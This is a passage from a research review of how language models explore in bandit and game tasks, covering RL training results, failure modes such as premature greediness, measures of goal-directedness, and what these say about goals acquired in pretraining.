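| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |

LaMer's advantage over ordinary RL thus disappeared on both Sokoban and WebShop, where Jiang and colleagues had found leads of 12 and 14 points. Yang and colleagues did not replicate the original setup exactly. They let the model reason at length before acting, which Jiang and colleagues had switched off, and tested it over more than three attempts. LaMer was also a baseline in their study, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully. Still, the extra attempts should have raised LaMer's WebShop score above the original 89.1%, but it was 70.3%. The size of LaMer's benefit evidently depends on details of the setup.

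MAGE's results support the idea of sacrificing early attempts. On Sokoban, it succeeded 40.6% of the time on the first attempt and 77.3% with more attempts. The Kuhn poker results are uninformative because the highest possible success rate is 65.6% and an untrained model reached 64.8%.

### Tests on entirely new games

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined repeated attempts with varied tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack. The model had three attempts at each task, with the full record of earlier attempts in its prompt, and was not asked to write reflections. Its reward was the number of successful attempts, which corresponds to g = 1.

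The two test games were not in the training data. One is a maze in which the agent sees only the neighbouring squares, and the other is a version of Mastermind with three guesses per attempt. The table shows success on the third attempt.

| Qwen3-8B | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22% | 27% |
| RL on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| RL on three attempts | 55% | 59% |

This is stronger evidence of transfer than the ALFWorld result, since the new games have different rules from the old ones. It also suggests that PAPRIKA's failure on Mastermind was avoidable, although the two versions of the game differ too much to compare directly. RL on single attempts made the model slightly worse at Mastermind, so variety in the training tasks alone was not enough.

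The change in exploration was smaller than the change in success. After failing once in the maze, the untrained model visited 1.6 new squares on its second attempt, the model trained with single-attempt RL visited 4.1, and the model trained on three attempts visited 4.7. Most of the increase came from single-attempt RL. The extra success probably came more from how the model used what it had found than from exploring more.

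A 14B version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these games. However, for this comparison of model sizes, Lin and colleagues reported the training checkpoint that scored highest on the test games, which favours their model.

### Finding information and using it

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how well a model gathers information and how well it uses that information. The agent plays ten related games in a row. In one example, it must guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always one of the same three numbers. An agent that detects this pattern can stop searching the whole range. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, did not detect the pattern when it was not told to look for one, and still started from the middle of the range in the ninth game.

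Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B either on single games or on sequences of ten games. Over ten games of number guessing, the untrained model earned a total of 2.23, the model trained on single games earned 3.36, and the model trained on sequences earned 5.78.

To find out why, they let one model play the first few games, then gave the full record of those games to another model, which played the rest. Rewards in the later games rose by 0.7% to 17.4% when the sequence-trained model played the early games, and by 13% to 30% when it played the later ones. On this task, it had mainly learned to use information rather than gather it, though the balance was different in other games. That may be because number guessing leaves little to explore, since any agent that finds the right answer in the early games has also found the pattern.

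Mittal and colleagues also trained a model on sequences from three games and tested it on a fourth. Averaged over the four choices of test game, the trained model earned 14% more than the untrained one, with gains ranging from 2% to 21%. They did not include a model trained on single games in this test, so the improvement could come from general practice at such games rather than learning to carry information from one game to the next.

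## What the trained models do on longer and unfamiliar problems

A model can do well on new tasks and still stop exploring too soon when a task lasts longer than those it trained on. To check for this, Chen and colleagues tested their Qwen 2.5 models on 300-step bandits after training them on 50-step bandits. The trained 7B models had about as little regret as UCB and Thompson sampling, largely because they had become greedier.

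### Results after 300 steps

Each model was trained on one of two kinds of five-armed bandit. In the Gaussian kind, each arm's true average reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with variance 1. In the Bernoulli kind, each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The table shows how the 7B models trained on Gaussian bandits did on 64 new ones. Suffix failures in the table are counted from step 150, the halfway point.

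| Policy | Average reward, 50 steps | Average reward, 300 steps | Best arm chosen, 300 steps | Arm with best record chosen, first 50 steps | Suffix failures (runs out of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 72% | 90% | 25% (16) |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 79% | 67% | 0% (0) |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 81% | 83% | 4.7% (3) |
| Untrained 7B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63% | 49% | 0% (0) |
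| Demonstrations | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81% | 84% | 6.2% (4) |
| RL, raw reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 80% | 78% | 4.7% (3) |
| RL, regret-based reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81% | 84% | 6.2% (4) |
| RL, UCB-matching reward | 0.92 | 1.05 | 86% | 85% | 9.4% (6) |

The failure rates depend on very few runs. The difference between six failures and UCB's three could easily be chance. The difference between six and none is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The model trained on raw rewards failed exactly as often as UCB, although Chen and colleagues write that the trained models fail more often than both the untrained model and the standard algorithms. They also write that the models that learned from UCB outperform it, but the lead in average reward is 0.01 per step, which is too small for 64 runs to establish.

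The untrained 7B model explored too much. In its first 50 steps, it chose the arm with the best record less often than even Thompson sampling. This share rose to about 69% over the remaining 250 steps, so the model did respond to its results, but it still chose other arms nearly a third of the time. It never abandoned the best arm, but it earned much less than any of the other policies. For this model, becoming greedier was mostly an improvement.

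Training also made the results vary more between runs. In most runs, the untrained model chose the best arm a moderate share of the time. The trained models chose it almost always in some runs and almost never in others, as the greedy policy does.

The 3B model started out greedy, with suffix failures in 8 of 64 runs before training. Training with the regret-based reward cut this to one run and training with the raw reward cut it to five, while the UCB-matching reward raised it to 11. Yet the model trained with the UCB-matching reward earned 0.95 per step over 300 steps, compared with only 0.75 for the one trained with the regret-based reward. During RL, the 3B model first explored more and later less, whereas the 7B model explored less and less throughout. Whether training makes a model explore more or less therefore depends partly on how much it explored at the start.

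### A bonus that stops growing

The 7B model with the UCB-matching reward had the most suffix failures of the trained 7B models. It replaced UCB's bonus with C × √(log(N + 1) / N), which depends on the arm's number of pulls, N, but not on the total number of steps, t.

Arm 0 in the worked example from the first section shows what this does. It had one pull, with a reward of −0.249. With C = 0.5, the model's formula gives

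−0.249 + 0.5 × √(log 2 / 1) = 0.17.

This sum stays at 0.17 no matter how often the model pulls the other arms. The model would return to arm 0 only if the sums of all four other arms fell below 0.17, and the leading arm's average alone is 1.015. Under real UCB, arm 0's sum is −0.249 + 0.5 × √(log t), which keeps growing. If the averages stay as they are, it overtakes the leading arm's sum after about 900 steps.

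Training on 50 steps cannot teach that return, because UCB never makes it within 50 steps. The two formulas lead to the same decision about arm 0 in every training run, so they earn the same reward for it. They sometimes lead to different decisions within 50 steps about arms closer to the leading arm, but in those cases the model's early arithmetic errors put the correct formula at a disadvantage.

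A teacher that explored more would make such returns earlier. With C = 1, UCB would go back to arm 0 about six steps later. Chen and colleagues chose C = 0.5 because it performed well on both kinds of training bandit, so the teacher was fairly greedy.

A 300-step test is also too short to show the difference on an arm like this one. A policy that followed the altered formula exactly would sometimes fail permanently. UCB's own three suffix failures are only delays, but the table counts both kinds of failure the same way.

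Chen and colleagues measured the match rate, the share of decisions in which a model chooses what UCB would choose from the same history. On familiar bandits, the match rates of the UCB-matching model and the demonstration model both stayed above 80% for the first 50 steps, and the demonstration model's was higher. The altered formula predicted the UCB-matching model's choices better than real UCB did, but the model did not follow it exactly. When it departed from the formula, it took the arm with the best record more than 86% of the time. The version trained on Bernoulli bandits settled on the simpler bonus C / √N, which has the same flaw and also appears in Schmied and colleagues' printed demonstrations.

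The demonstration model had an advantage on longer runs, because its training text spelled out UCB's calculation, including log t, and in principle it could keep applying the formula. But the errors in its calculated values jumped at step 51, the first step beyond the length of its training runs.

### Negative rewards and noisier bandits

Chen and colleagues also changed the bandits, testing 15 variants in all. The clearest failure came from the model trained on demonstrations from Bernoulli bandits. Rewards of 0 and 1 never produce a negative average, so its training included no examples of adding UCB's bonus to a negative number. On Gaussian bandits it often got these sums wrong, and then didn't use the results.

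On Gaussian bandits with a variance of 3, the fine-tuned model chose an arm other than the one it had just given the highest value in 78% of decisions. When the researchers lowered all the average rewards by 1, which makes negative numbers more common, the share rose to 89%. When they raised the averages by 1, the share fell to 44%. The pattern resembles the knowing-doing gap, except that here the calculations were often wrong too, and fine-tuning had apparently caused the problem. Chen and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that training on a narrow task damaged a skill the model already had. They suggest mixing mathematical data into the training.

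The demonstration model trained on Gaussian bandits, which had seen negative rewards, kept a high match rate on every kind of bandit tested. The UCB-matching model trained on Bernoulli bandits also handled Gaussian ones, which is the main support for the paper's conclusion that RL transfers more reliably than demonstrations. That conclusion does not extend to RL in general, because the 7B models that learned from raw or regret-based rewards had more variable worst-case results on unfamiliar bandits. At 3B, the demonstration model also had the lowest regret almost everywhere, except for the same failure on negative rewards.

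With ten arms instead of five, the trained 7B models' performance stayed stable, while the untrained model soon stopped getting better at finding the best arm.

More noise hurt the trained models only when it made the best arm harder to identify. They did well when the arms' true averages spread out along with the noise, but poorly when the averages stayed between 0 and 1 while the variance of the rewards rose to 3 or 5. In the Gaussian training bandits, the best of five arms beats the second-best by 0.67 on average, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. With averages between 0 and 1 and a variance of 3, the typical gap is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 1.73. By a rough calculation, distinguishing the two best arms then takes nearly 50 times as many pulls, so a model that has learned to commit after a handful of pulls will often choose the wrong arm. The model trained on raw rewards,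 the least greedy of the trained 7B models, began to show a slight advantage in this setting.

### Why Gemma 2 seemed to explore more after RL

These results seem to conflict with the increase in action coverage that Schmied and colleagues found after RL, but the two experiments differ in almost every way that could matter.

| | Schmied and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
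| History in the prompt | Every step | Counts and averages |
| Arms | 10 or 20 | 5 |
| Length of test | 50 steps | 300 steps |
| Measure | Share of arms tried at least once | Whether the best arm is ever chosen again |
| Behaviour before training | Stuck on a few arms | Choices spread too widely |

Both findings can be true of a single model. It could try more arms at the start of a run and also abandon them sooner, which would increase both coverage and suffix failures.

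The history format probably explains part of the difference in starting behaviour. Schmied and colleagues also tested untrained Qwen 2.5 models, including the 7B version, with a raw history, and none tried more than 35% of the arms in a twenty-armed bandit. So the 7B model, which spread its choices too widely when given a summary and five arms, looked greedy when given a raw history and twenty arms. The rewards may also matter, because Austin and colleagues found that negative rewards make models explore more, and about half the arms in the Gaussian bandits have negative average rewards.

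Models can also show all-or-nothing behaviour without bandit training. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents decided 50 times which of two other agents should do a task. In most of the 30 runs, they chose the better agent either nearly every time or hardly ever, depending on which agent they had settled on in the first few rounds. UCB usually found the better agent and still occasionally tried the other.

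A proper comparison would measure coverage and suffix failures on the same models before and after training. Schmied and colleagues extended some runs to 100 steps and found that coverage stayed flat after the early steps, but they did this only with untrained models.

### When greed is the right answer

Over 50 steps, the greedy policy earned as much as UCB, so a model that becomes greedy in 50-step training may have learned a suitable policy for that length. The value of retrying an arm that has done poorly depends on how many steps remain.

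For arm 0, suppose the true averages and rewards follow the same distributions as in the Gaussian training bandits. After one pull at −0.249, arm 0 has about a 10% chance of being better than the leading arm, and pulling it again gives up about 1.0 in expected reward. Knowing its true average exactly would add only about 0.037 in expected reward per remaining step, because the leading arm would usually turn out to be better. With 30 steps left, even a single pull that revealed the true average would gain barely more reward than it gave up. A real pull is noisy and reveals much less. Committing to four extra pulls in a row increases the expected total reward only if at least about 440 steps remain.

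By this calculation, ignoring arm 0 is correct in a run of 50 steps, probably still correct in a run of 300, and a mistake in a run of several thousand. UCB with C = 0.5 does not depend on the length of the run, so it returns to arm 0 after about 900 steps even if the run is about to end.

Longer training runs alone would not fix this, because the RL setup also discounts later rewards. With Chen and colleagues' discount of 0.95 per step, all future steps together count for as much as 19 immediate ones. Even in a run that never ended, perfect knowledge of arm 0 would be worth 19 × 0.037 = 0.7, less than the reward given up by pulling it.

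The prompt is another obstacle, because the published examples give the counts and averages but not the number of steps remaining. A model receives the same text at step 20 of a 50-step run as at step 20 of a 300-step run, so it cannot explore more in the longer one. Schmied and colleagues do state in their prompts that there are 50 steps, but they trained on no other length.

Exploration can also look like a failure when the test is too short for its benefits to show. Schmied and colleagues note in an appendix to their 2026 version that Gemma 2 9B had higher regret after RL than before it on bandits with medium noise, an exception to their general statement that RL lowered regret for both model sizes. They suggest that RL may have taught the model to explore more, and that 50 steps were too few for the benefits to outweigh the added regret.

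The greedy policy works on some problems no matter how long the run lasts. In *Greedy Algorithms for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) study bandits in which the player knows how the arms' rewards are related. They prove that the greedy policy's regret is sublinear if the player can learn enough from the arms it pulls to identify better ones, and linear otherwise. For example, if two arms' chances of paying out always add up to 100%, a player who learns that one pays 30% of the time knows that the other pays 70%, and cannot get stuck on the worse one. In the bandits of Chen and colleagues, one arm's rewards carry no information about another's, so the greedy policy can get stuck permanently.

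### Training that looks further ahead

A reward for the task alone can teach exploration under some conditions. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, propose three conditions: the environment has recurring regularities, the agent remembers its experience, and training gives early actions credit for much later rewards. Their agents learned to seek information in bandits and grid worlds without an exploration bonus, and stopped doing so when the researchers removed the regularities or the memory. The bandits of Chen and colleagues meet the first two conditions, since the best arm stays the best and the prompt summarises past pulls, but their setup is weak on the third, credit for later rewards.

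Even training that counts all later rewards can stall if exploring lowers reward at first. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman, 2023) describes this problem in meta-RL methods that maximise total reward. Until the agent can use what it finds, exploring only lowers its reward, so training discourages the exploration it needs to learn to use its findings. Norman's method trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit. This resembles the separate exploration runs that Ye and colleagues mixed into their training.

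*Clearing the Fog* (2026), a follow-up study, finds similar short-sightedness in more realistic tasks. It found that exploratory actions made up only 0.10% of the actions in expert demonstrations for language-model agents. In WebShop, a model fine-tuned on such data almost never used the "Next" or "Back" buttons to look at other products. Further training, including two RL methods, made the agents about 20% more likely to select items on the current page but did not make them look further. The agents tried the other buttons too rarely for RL to reinforce their use.

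Large commercial models can show the same rigidity in their choice of overall strategy. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), frontier agents had ten hours to improve a small language model through further training. They carried out their plans reliably, but each settled on its usual strategy before seeing any experimental results. The researchers then restarted some runs partway through with a different strategy and found that better results had been possible. Because the researchers chose both when to restart and which strategy to use, the experiment doesn't show how easily an agent could have found the better strategy on its own.

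### Tests that could reveal real exploration

A much longer run would be the most direct way to distinguish a policy that returns to an arm late from one that never returns, but a few prompts with invented histories could also do this and would take less computation. Since the prompts of Chen and colleagues contain only counts and averages, a researcher can write one for step 2,000 without playing any of the earlier steps. Suppose arm 0 has been pulled once, with a reward of −0.249, the leading arm has more than 1,900 pulls with an average of 1.015, and the other arms have enough pulls to rule them out. UCB with C = 0.5 gives arm 0 a sum of 1.13 and the leading arm 1.05, so it returns to arm 0. The altered formula gives arm 0 only 0.17, so it does not return.

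Varied choices do not prove that a model is exploring, because they may be random. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that raising the temperature mainly changed how models' behaviour looked, while the underlying strategy stayed rigid. The untrained 7B model's varied choices may also have been random. If it was exploring, it should have favoured arms with few pulls over equally good arms with many. The share of choices that went to the arm with the best record does not measure that preference.

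A model can also score low because it uses good information poorly. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested models' ability to explore separately from their ability to use data they already have. When models only had to pick the best option from given data, all of them did worse than simple linear regression, even with tools or summaries. They were more useful for exploring very large sets of options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest which ones to try.

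*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates exploration from exploitation in a single run. It measures how much reward an agent would still miss if it made perfect use of everything it had found, and calls this the exploration gap. Only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended with a smaller gap than a policy of random moves. Measuring this gap for the trained bandit players would show how much of their gain came from finding better arms and how much from sticking to good ones.

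Varying the number of remaining steps would be another useful test, if the model has trained on runs of different lengths and the prompt states the length. A model that explores to earn more reward later should try arm 0 again when 5,000 steps remain, but not when only ten remain.

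## What the need for training says about goals acquired in pretraining

Many language models need training before they explore well, even when their prompts tell them to earn as much reward as possible. This may be evidence about whether they have goals. Several dangers that AI safety researchers study, such as an AI that deceives people or seeks power, involve a system that pursues a goal over a long time. If pretraining alone produced such systems, their goals would be in place before anyone trained them to act. Poor exploration suggests that it does not, by an argument in three steps:

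1. A system that pursues reward under uncertainty gathers information when this raises the reward it can expect.
2. Language models whose prompts tell them to maximise reward often fail to gather such information.
3. Pretraining has therefore not given these models a robust drive to maximise the reward in their prompts.

The conclusion is narrow, since it doesn't rule out a weak or unreliable drive, or goals unrelated to the prompt. Even so, each step in the argument is open to doubt. The information may not have been worth gathering, the models may have lacked skill rather than drive, and nearly all of them had received much more training after pretraining.

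### Measuring goal-directedness

A model can earn little reward because it is incapable or because it does not use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their measure is

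GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the average reward the model earns, R₀ is what random choices would earn, and R_c is what the model would earn if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and a model with its measuring skills could average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 if it does its best.

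MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They measure how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among n options, the score is

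MEG = average of log p(choice) − log(1/n),

where p(choice) is the probability that the goal hypothesis gives to what the system did. To allow for imperfect agents, they consider every level of success at the goal, take the most random policy that reaches each level, and use whichever one predicts best. Scores for several choices add up.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always goes the other way, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the location of the cheese.

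This measure does not adjust for ability, so a mouse that often fails to smell the cheese scores as low as one that cares little about it. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, the scores of the best policies for reaching it fell, because success is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for a goal when many policies achieve it.

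Both measures can be applied only after someone proposes a goal. A model that presses the blue button 500 times looks aimless if the proposed goal is reward, but perfectly goal-directed if the goal is pressing blue. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the highest score when its own actions can count as the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because both behavioural and internal measures have problems. This is less of a difficulty for the argument about exploration, because the prompt states the goal and we only need to measure how well it explains the behaviour.

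### Abilities that models have but do not use

Step 2 supports the conclusion only if the models could have explored. Some failures clearly come from a lack of skill. GPT-4 explored successfully once a program summarised its history and the prompt made it reason, which suggests that it had been struggling to keep track of past results. But Gemma 2 27B often worked out that it should try a new arm and then chose a familiar one, so a lack of skill cannot explain every failure.

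Everitt and colleagues tested this more systematically with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 7.5 and 8 cm high, a single measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about 32% of the time. With nine measurements of each, this falls to about 9%.

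They first asked models only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded the errors. Then they asked for the tallest possible tower of two blocks. To find R_c, they simulated a builder that made errors of the recorded size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. All eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Most did clearly worse than their measuring skills allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

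In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then built a poor tower without doing so. This is better evidence for step 2 than most bandit results. A model that refuses to try a new arm in a bandit may be avoiding a loss, but measuring the blocks again would have taken extra steps without lowering the reward.

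A separate check found that the longer prompts of the larger task did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance a little, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models also ranked similarly across four kinds of block task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

A competing goal could produce the same behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies often train their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model with that habit would stop measuring early. In that case, training after pretraining would have caused the failure, so we could infer little from it about what pretraining had produced.

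*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) examined whether models recognize on their own that a goal requires exploration. Some prompts gave only a broad objective, while others told the model to explore. With only the broad objective, models often committed early to a poor arm. A person who wants to win the most money from several unfamiliar slot machines usually knows to try them all without being told.

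Models do much better when nothing is hidden. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in small, fully visible mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, so it was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

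They had chosen fully visible mazes partly because language models, even the most advanced, do poorly when they can see only part of a maze. So a model can pursue a goal, including through intermediate steps, and still be bad at finding the information it needs. Exploration tests only one part of goal-directedness, and a model that fails at it may still have the other parts.

### When exploring is worth the cost

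A bandit player who stops exploring may still be pursuing reward, since exploring in a short run may lose more reward than it gains. Psychologists designed the horizon task around this problem. The player sees four results from two slot machines and then makes either one choice or six. In some games, three of the four results come from one machine and one from the other.

Learning about the less familiar machine may be useful when six choices remain, but not when only one does. A player who seeks information to earn more later should therefore be more likely to start with the less familiar machine in the longer games. People do this, which is known as directed exploration. A simple liking for novelty can't explain the difference, because it would have the same effect in both kinds of game.

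In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text version of the task and found no directed exploration. The estimated effect of having six choices was −0.15 ± 0.27, where a positive number would mean more interest in the less familiar machine. GPT-3's choices were somewhat random, as people's are, but unlike people's, they did not become more random in longer games. The number of choices left appeared to have no effect on its behavior.

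It also favoured whichever machine had appeared more often in the prompt, much like the frequency bias in Gemma 2. Binz and Schulz likewise attribute this partly to pretraining. They are not surprised that it lacked directed exploration, because it learned by passively predicting text, whereas people learn by asking questions and trying things out.

Yet GPT-3 earned more than the human players, with a lower average regret (2.72 versus 3.24). People improved more over the six choices, but their lead over GPT-3 on the last choice was too small to distinguish from chance. Information evidently had little value in this task. A perfect maximiser would still explore slightly more in the longer games, but a system that pursued reward only approximately could skip that extra exploration and lose very little.

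The block task and the horizon task complement each other. In the block task, models pass up useful information that they could get at no sacrifice. In the horizon task, GPT-3 doesn't respond when the value of information changes, though the stakes are low. A short horizon could explain the horizon task result but not the block task result.

### What base models do

Most of these experiments provide little direct evidence about pretraining, because the models had also been trained to follow requests. Even the "base" agent in the search experiments of Zhai and colleagues is an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Binz and Schulz call their main model only "Davinci". In 2022, OpenAI used that name for the original GPT-3 and, with a prefix, for versions trained on instructions, so their result may or may not describe a model with pretraining alone.

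The best evidence on base models comes from *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), which ran seven psychology experiments, including the horizon task, on 35 language models. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, but they can complete a text. Each prompt therefore described the casino and the earlier results, then ended mid-answer at the word "Machine", so the model only had to supply the letter.

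One of the base models, LLaMA-2-70 (70 billion parameters), scored higher than people on the horizon task but explored less, like most of the well-known models in the comparison. Its instruction-tuned version, LLaMA-2-70-chat, was the exception because it showed more random exploration than people, meaning that its choices depended less on the earlier rewards when more choices remained.

This result fits the claim that pretraining does not produce a habit of seeking information, but it comes from comparing only one pair of models on a task where exploring brings little benefit. The models also had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, so the test could have missed an ability that appears only when they do.

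The two models also differed in patience. When offered a smaller sum now or a larger one later, LLaMA-2-70 tended to choose the smaller sum and the chat version the larger one. A system that gives little weight to later rewards has little reason to explore, so the base model's behaviour is at least consistent. The test had about a dozen questions, each asked once, which is too few to establish a general trait.

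The comparison shows that later training can change how a model makes decisions without much changing how well it scores. The behaviour of a chat model is therefore a poor guide to the behaviour of its base model. Instruction tuning might have weakened a drive the base model had, for example by rewarding quick answers. It might equally have added some goal-directedness, in which case base models would explore even less than the published results suggest.

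### Prediction without a goal of its own

The argument so far treats the model as a single agent that either has a drive to maximise reward or lacks it. The pseudonymous writer janus proposed a different picture in the essay *Simulators* (2022). A model trained to predict text learns to continue texts by and about all sorts of people, so it resembles a simulator that can run many characters. The characters have goals, but the simulator need not share them. Evan Hubinger and colleagues worked out some consequences for AI safety in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which treats a pretrained model as a predictor whose output depends on the situation the prompt implies.

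On this view, a bandit prompt leads the model to imitate a character, who may be a careless gambler. Poor exploration would then reflect the character the model is imitating, and the model might still be able to imitate one who explores well. The view explains why small changes to a prompt can affect exploration so much, which would be strange if the model had a fixed aim.

It also helps to explain why models get stuck, since the self-delusion described earlier can affect a pure predictor but not a reward maximiser.

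*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) provides some evidence that language models have learned how people play bandits. Before fine-tuning on human choices, Qwen3 models predicted people's choices in a two-armed bandit experiment with an average loss of 0.39 to 0.43, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This is equivalent to giving the option the person chose a probability of about 65% to 68% instead of 50%. Fine-tuning raised that probability to about 75%. Part of the success before fine-tuning could come from simply predicting that people will repeat their previous choices, so the figures do not prove that the models had learned how people explore.

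If the simulator view is right, step 3 remains true but matters less. Pretraining would not have given the model a drive to maximise reward, yet the right prompt could still produce a character that has one. That character still could not do arithmetic that is beyond the model. The view can be tested, because it implies that a base model should explore more when the prompt reads like the logbook of an expert in bandit problems than when it reads like an account of a tourist's evening at a casino, even if both contain the same results.

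### Does training draw out an ability or add one?

The amount of training data a model needs before it explores does not alone show whether pretraining supplied the ability. If a little training is enough, pretraining may already have supplied it. PAPRIKA's roughly 22,500 training examples made the model better at choosing the best button in bandits, a task that was not among them. But a model can also learn a simple rule from few examples. And a little training is not always enough, since Gemma 2 2B still explored too little after training on millions of decisions.

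Improvements without any training are more informative, since they cannot have added anything to the weights. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, change only how a program picks an action from the model's output. The model first lists up to 20 possible actions, and the program removes those it has already tried in the same situation. It then scores each remaining action by how probable the model finds its wording, with a deduction if some words are much less probable than others. Finally, it draws an action with a probability proportional to

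exp(λ × score).

When λ is 0, all the listed actions are equally likely. If two actions score 0.8 and 0.3, the program picks the higher-scoring one 82% of the time at λ = 3 and practically always at λ = 40. In bandits, λ rises from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule, passing 3 about halfway through the run.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the harder five-button problem, with 20 runs of 500 steps and a summarised history. Pressing buttons at random would give an expected regret of 80.

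| Method | Regret | Steps on the best button | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 90.0 | 10% | 90% |
| Temperature 1 | 86.9 | 13% | 85% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 68% | 0% |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 37.2 | 70% | 0% |
| DORA | 28.7 | 70% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 74% | 0% |
| UCB | 17.6 | 82% | 1% |

At temperature 0, the model did worse than random choice. Its figures match what it would get by pressing a single button throughout each run, if that button was the best one in two runs out of 20. Nothing in this behaviour suggests that the model was trying to earn reward, although it had a summary of its results.

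At temperature 1.5, the same model pressed the best button 68% of the time. The added randomness made it try other buttons, and it then favoured the one that gave the highest rewards. The try-all experiments with Gemma 2 27B also suggest that the model could use the information once it had it. In both cases the exploration came from outside the model, as it does with DORA, whose schedule sets when to explore and when to stop. These results show that the models could already learn from rewards, but not that they already tended to seek information.

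In text adventure games, Gurjar and colleagues let the model decide at each step whether to explore and how much. In TextWorld, a set of cooking games, Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 41% to 50%, and the number of times the model fell into repetitive loops dropped from more than 600 to 185. Picking at random from the listed actions did worse than using the model normally, so variety alone was not enough. But the program removed actions that the model had already tried, so it forced some of the exploration.

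Entropic activation steering, which also requires no training, adds a precomputed vector to the model's activations to influence how much it explores. Its existence suggests that networks contain an adjustable internal signal related to uncertainty about a choice.

Zhai and colleagues asked the question about reinforcement learning directly: does it let agents solve new problems, or only solve familiar ones more reliably? Their measure, PASS@(k, T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows T rounds of searching. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, they estimate it as

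1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

where the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. A large k shows whether the agent can ever solve a problem. A larger T matters for questions such as the nationality of a film's director, because the agent has to find out who directed the film before it can look up the nationality. No number of one-search attempts can replace the second search.

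Zhai and colleagues trained one agent with RL and another by imitation on the same 200 problems, then tested each on 100 of these two-step questions, with 64 attempts per question. The starting model solved 77 at least once. The RL agent solved 81, gaining five that the starting model had missed and losing one it had solved. The imitation agent solved 73, gaining three and losing seven. They conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

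Two things weaken this conclusion. A split of five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Also, a model that fails 64 times may still be able to solve the problem. If its chance of success is 1% per attempt, it will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time. If training raises that chance to 5%, it will fail all 64 only about 4% of the time. The problem would then seem newly solvable, even though the model could occasionally solve it before training.

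The researchers' explanation fits this reading. They found that RL mostly shifted probability towards strategies the model already had. Neither agent benefited from more than two rounds of searching, and the RL agent's wording differed from the starting model's more in its reasoning than in its searches. RL had mainly taught it to use its search results better. On a single attempt, the RL agent did slightly worse than the starting model, at 33.5% against 36.3%, even though the training rewards single attempts.

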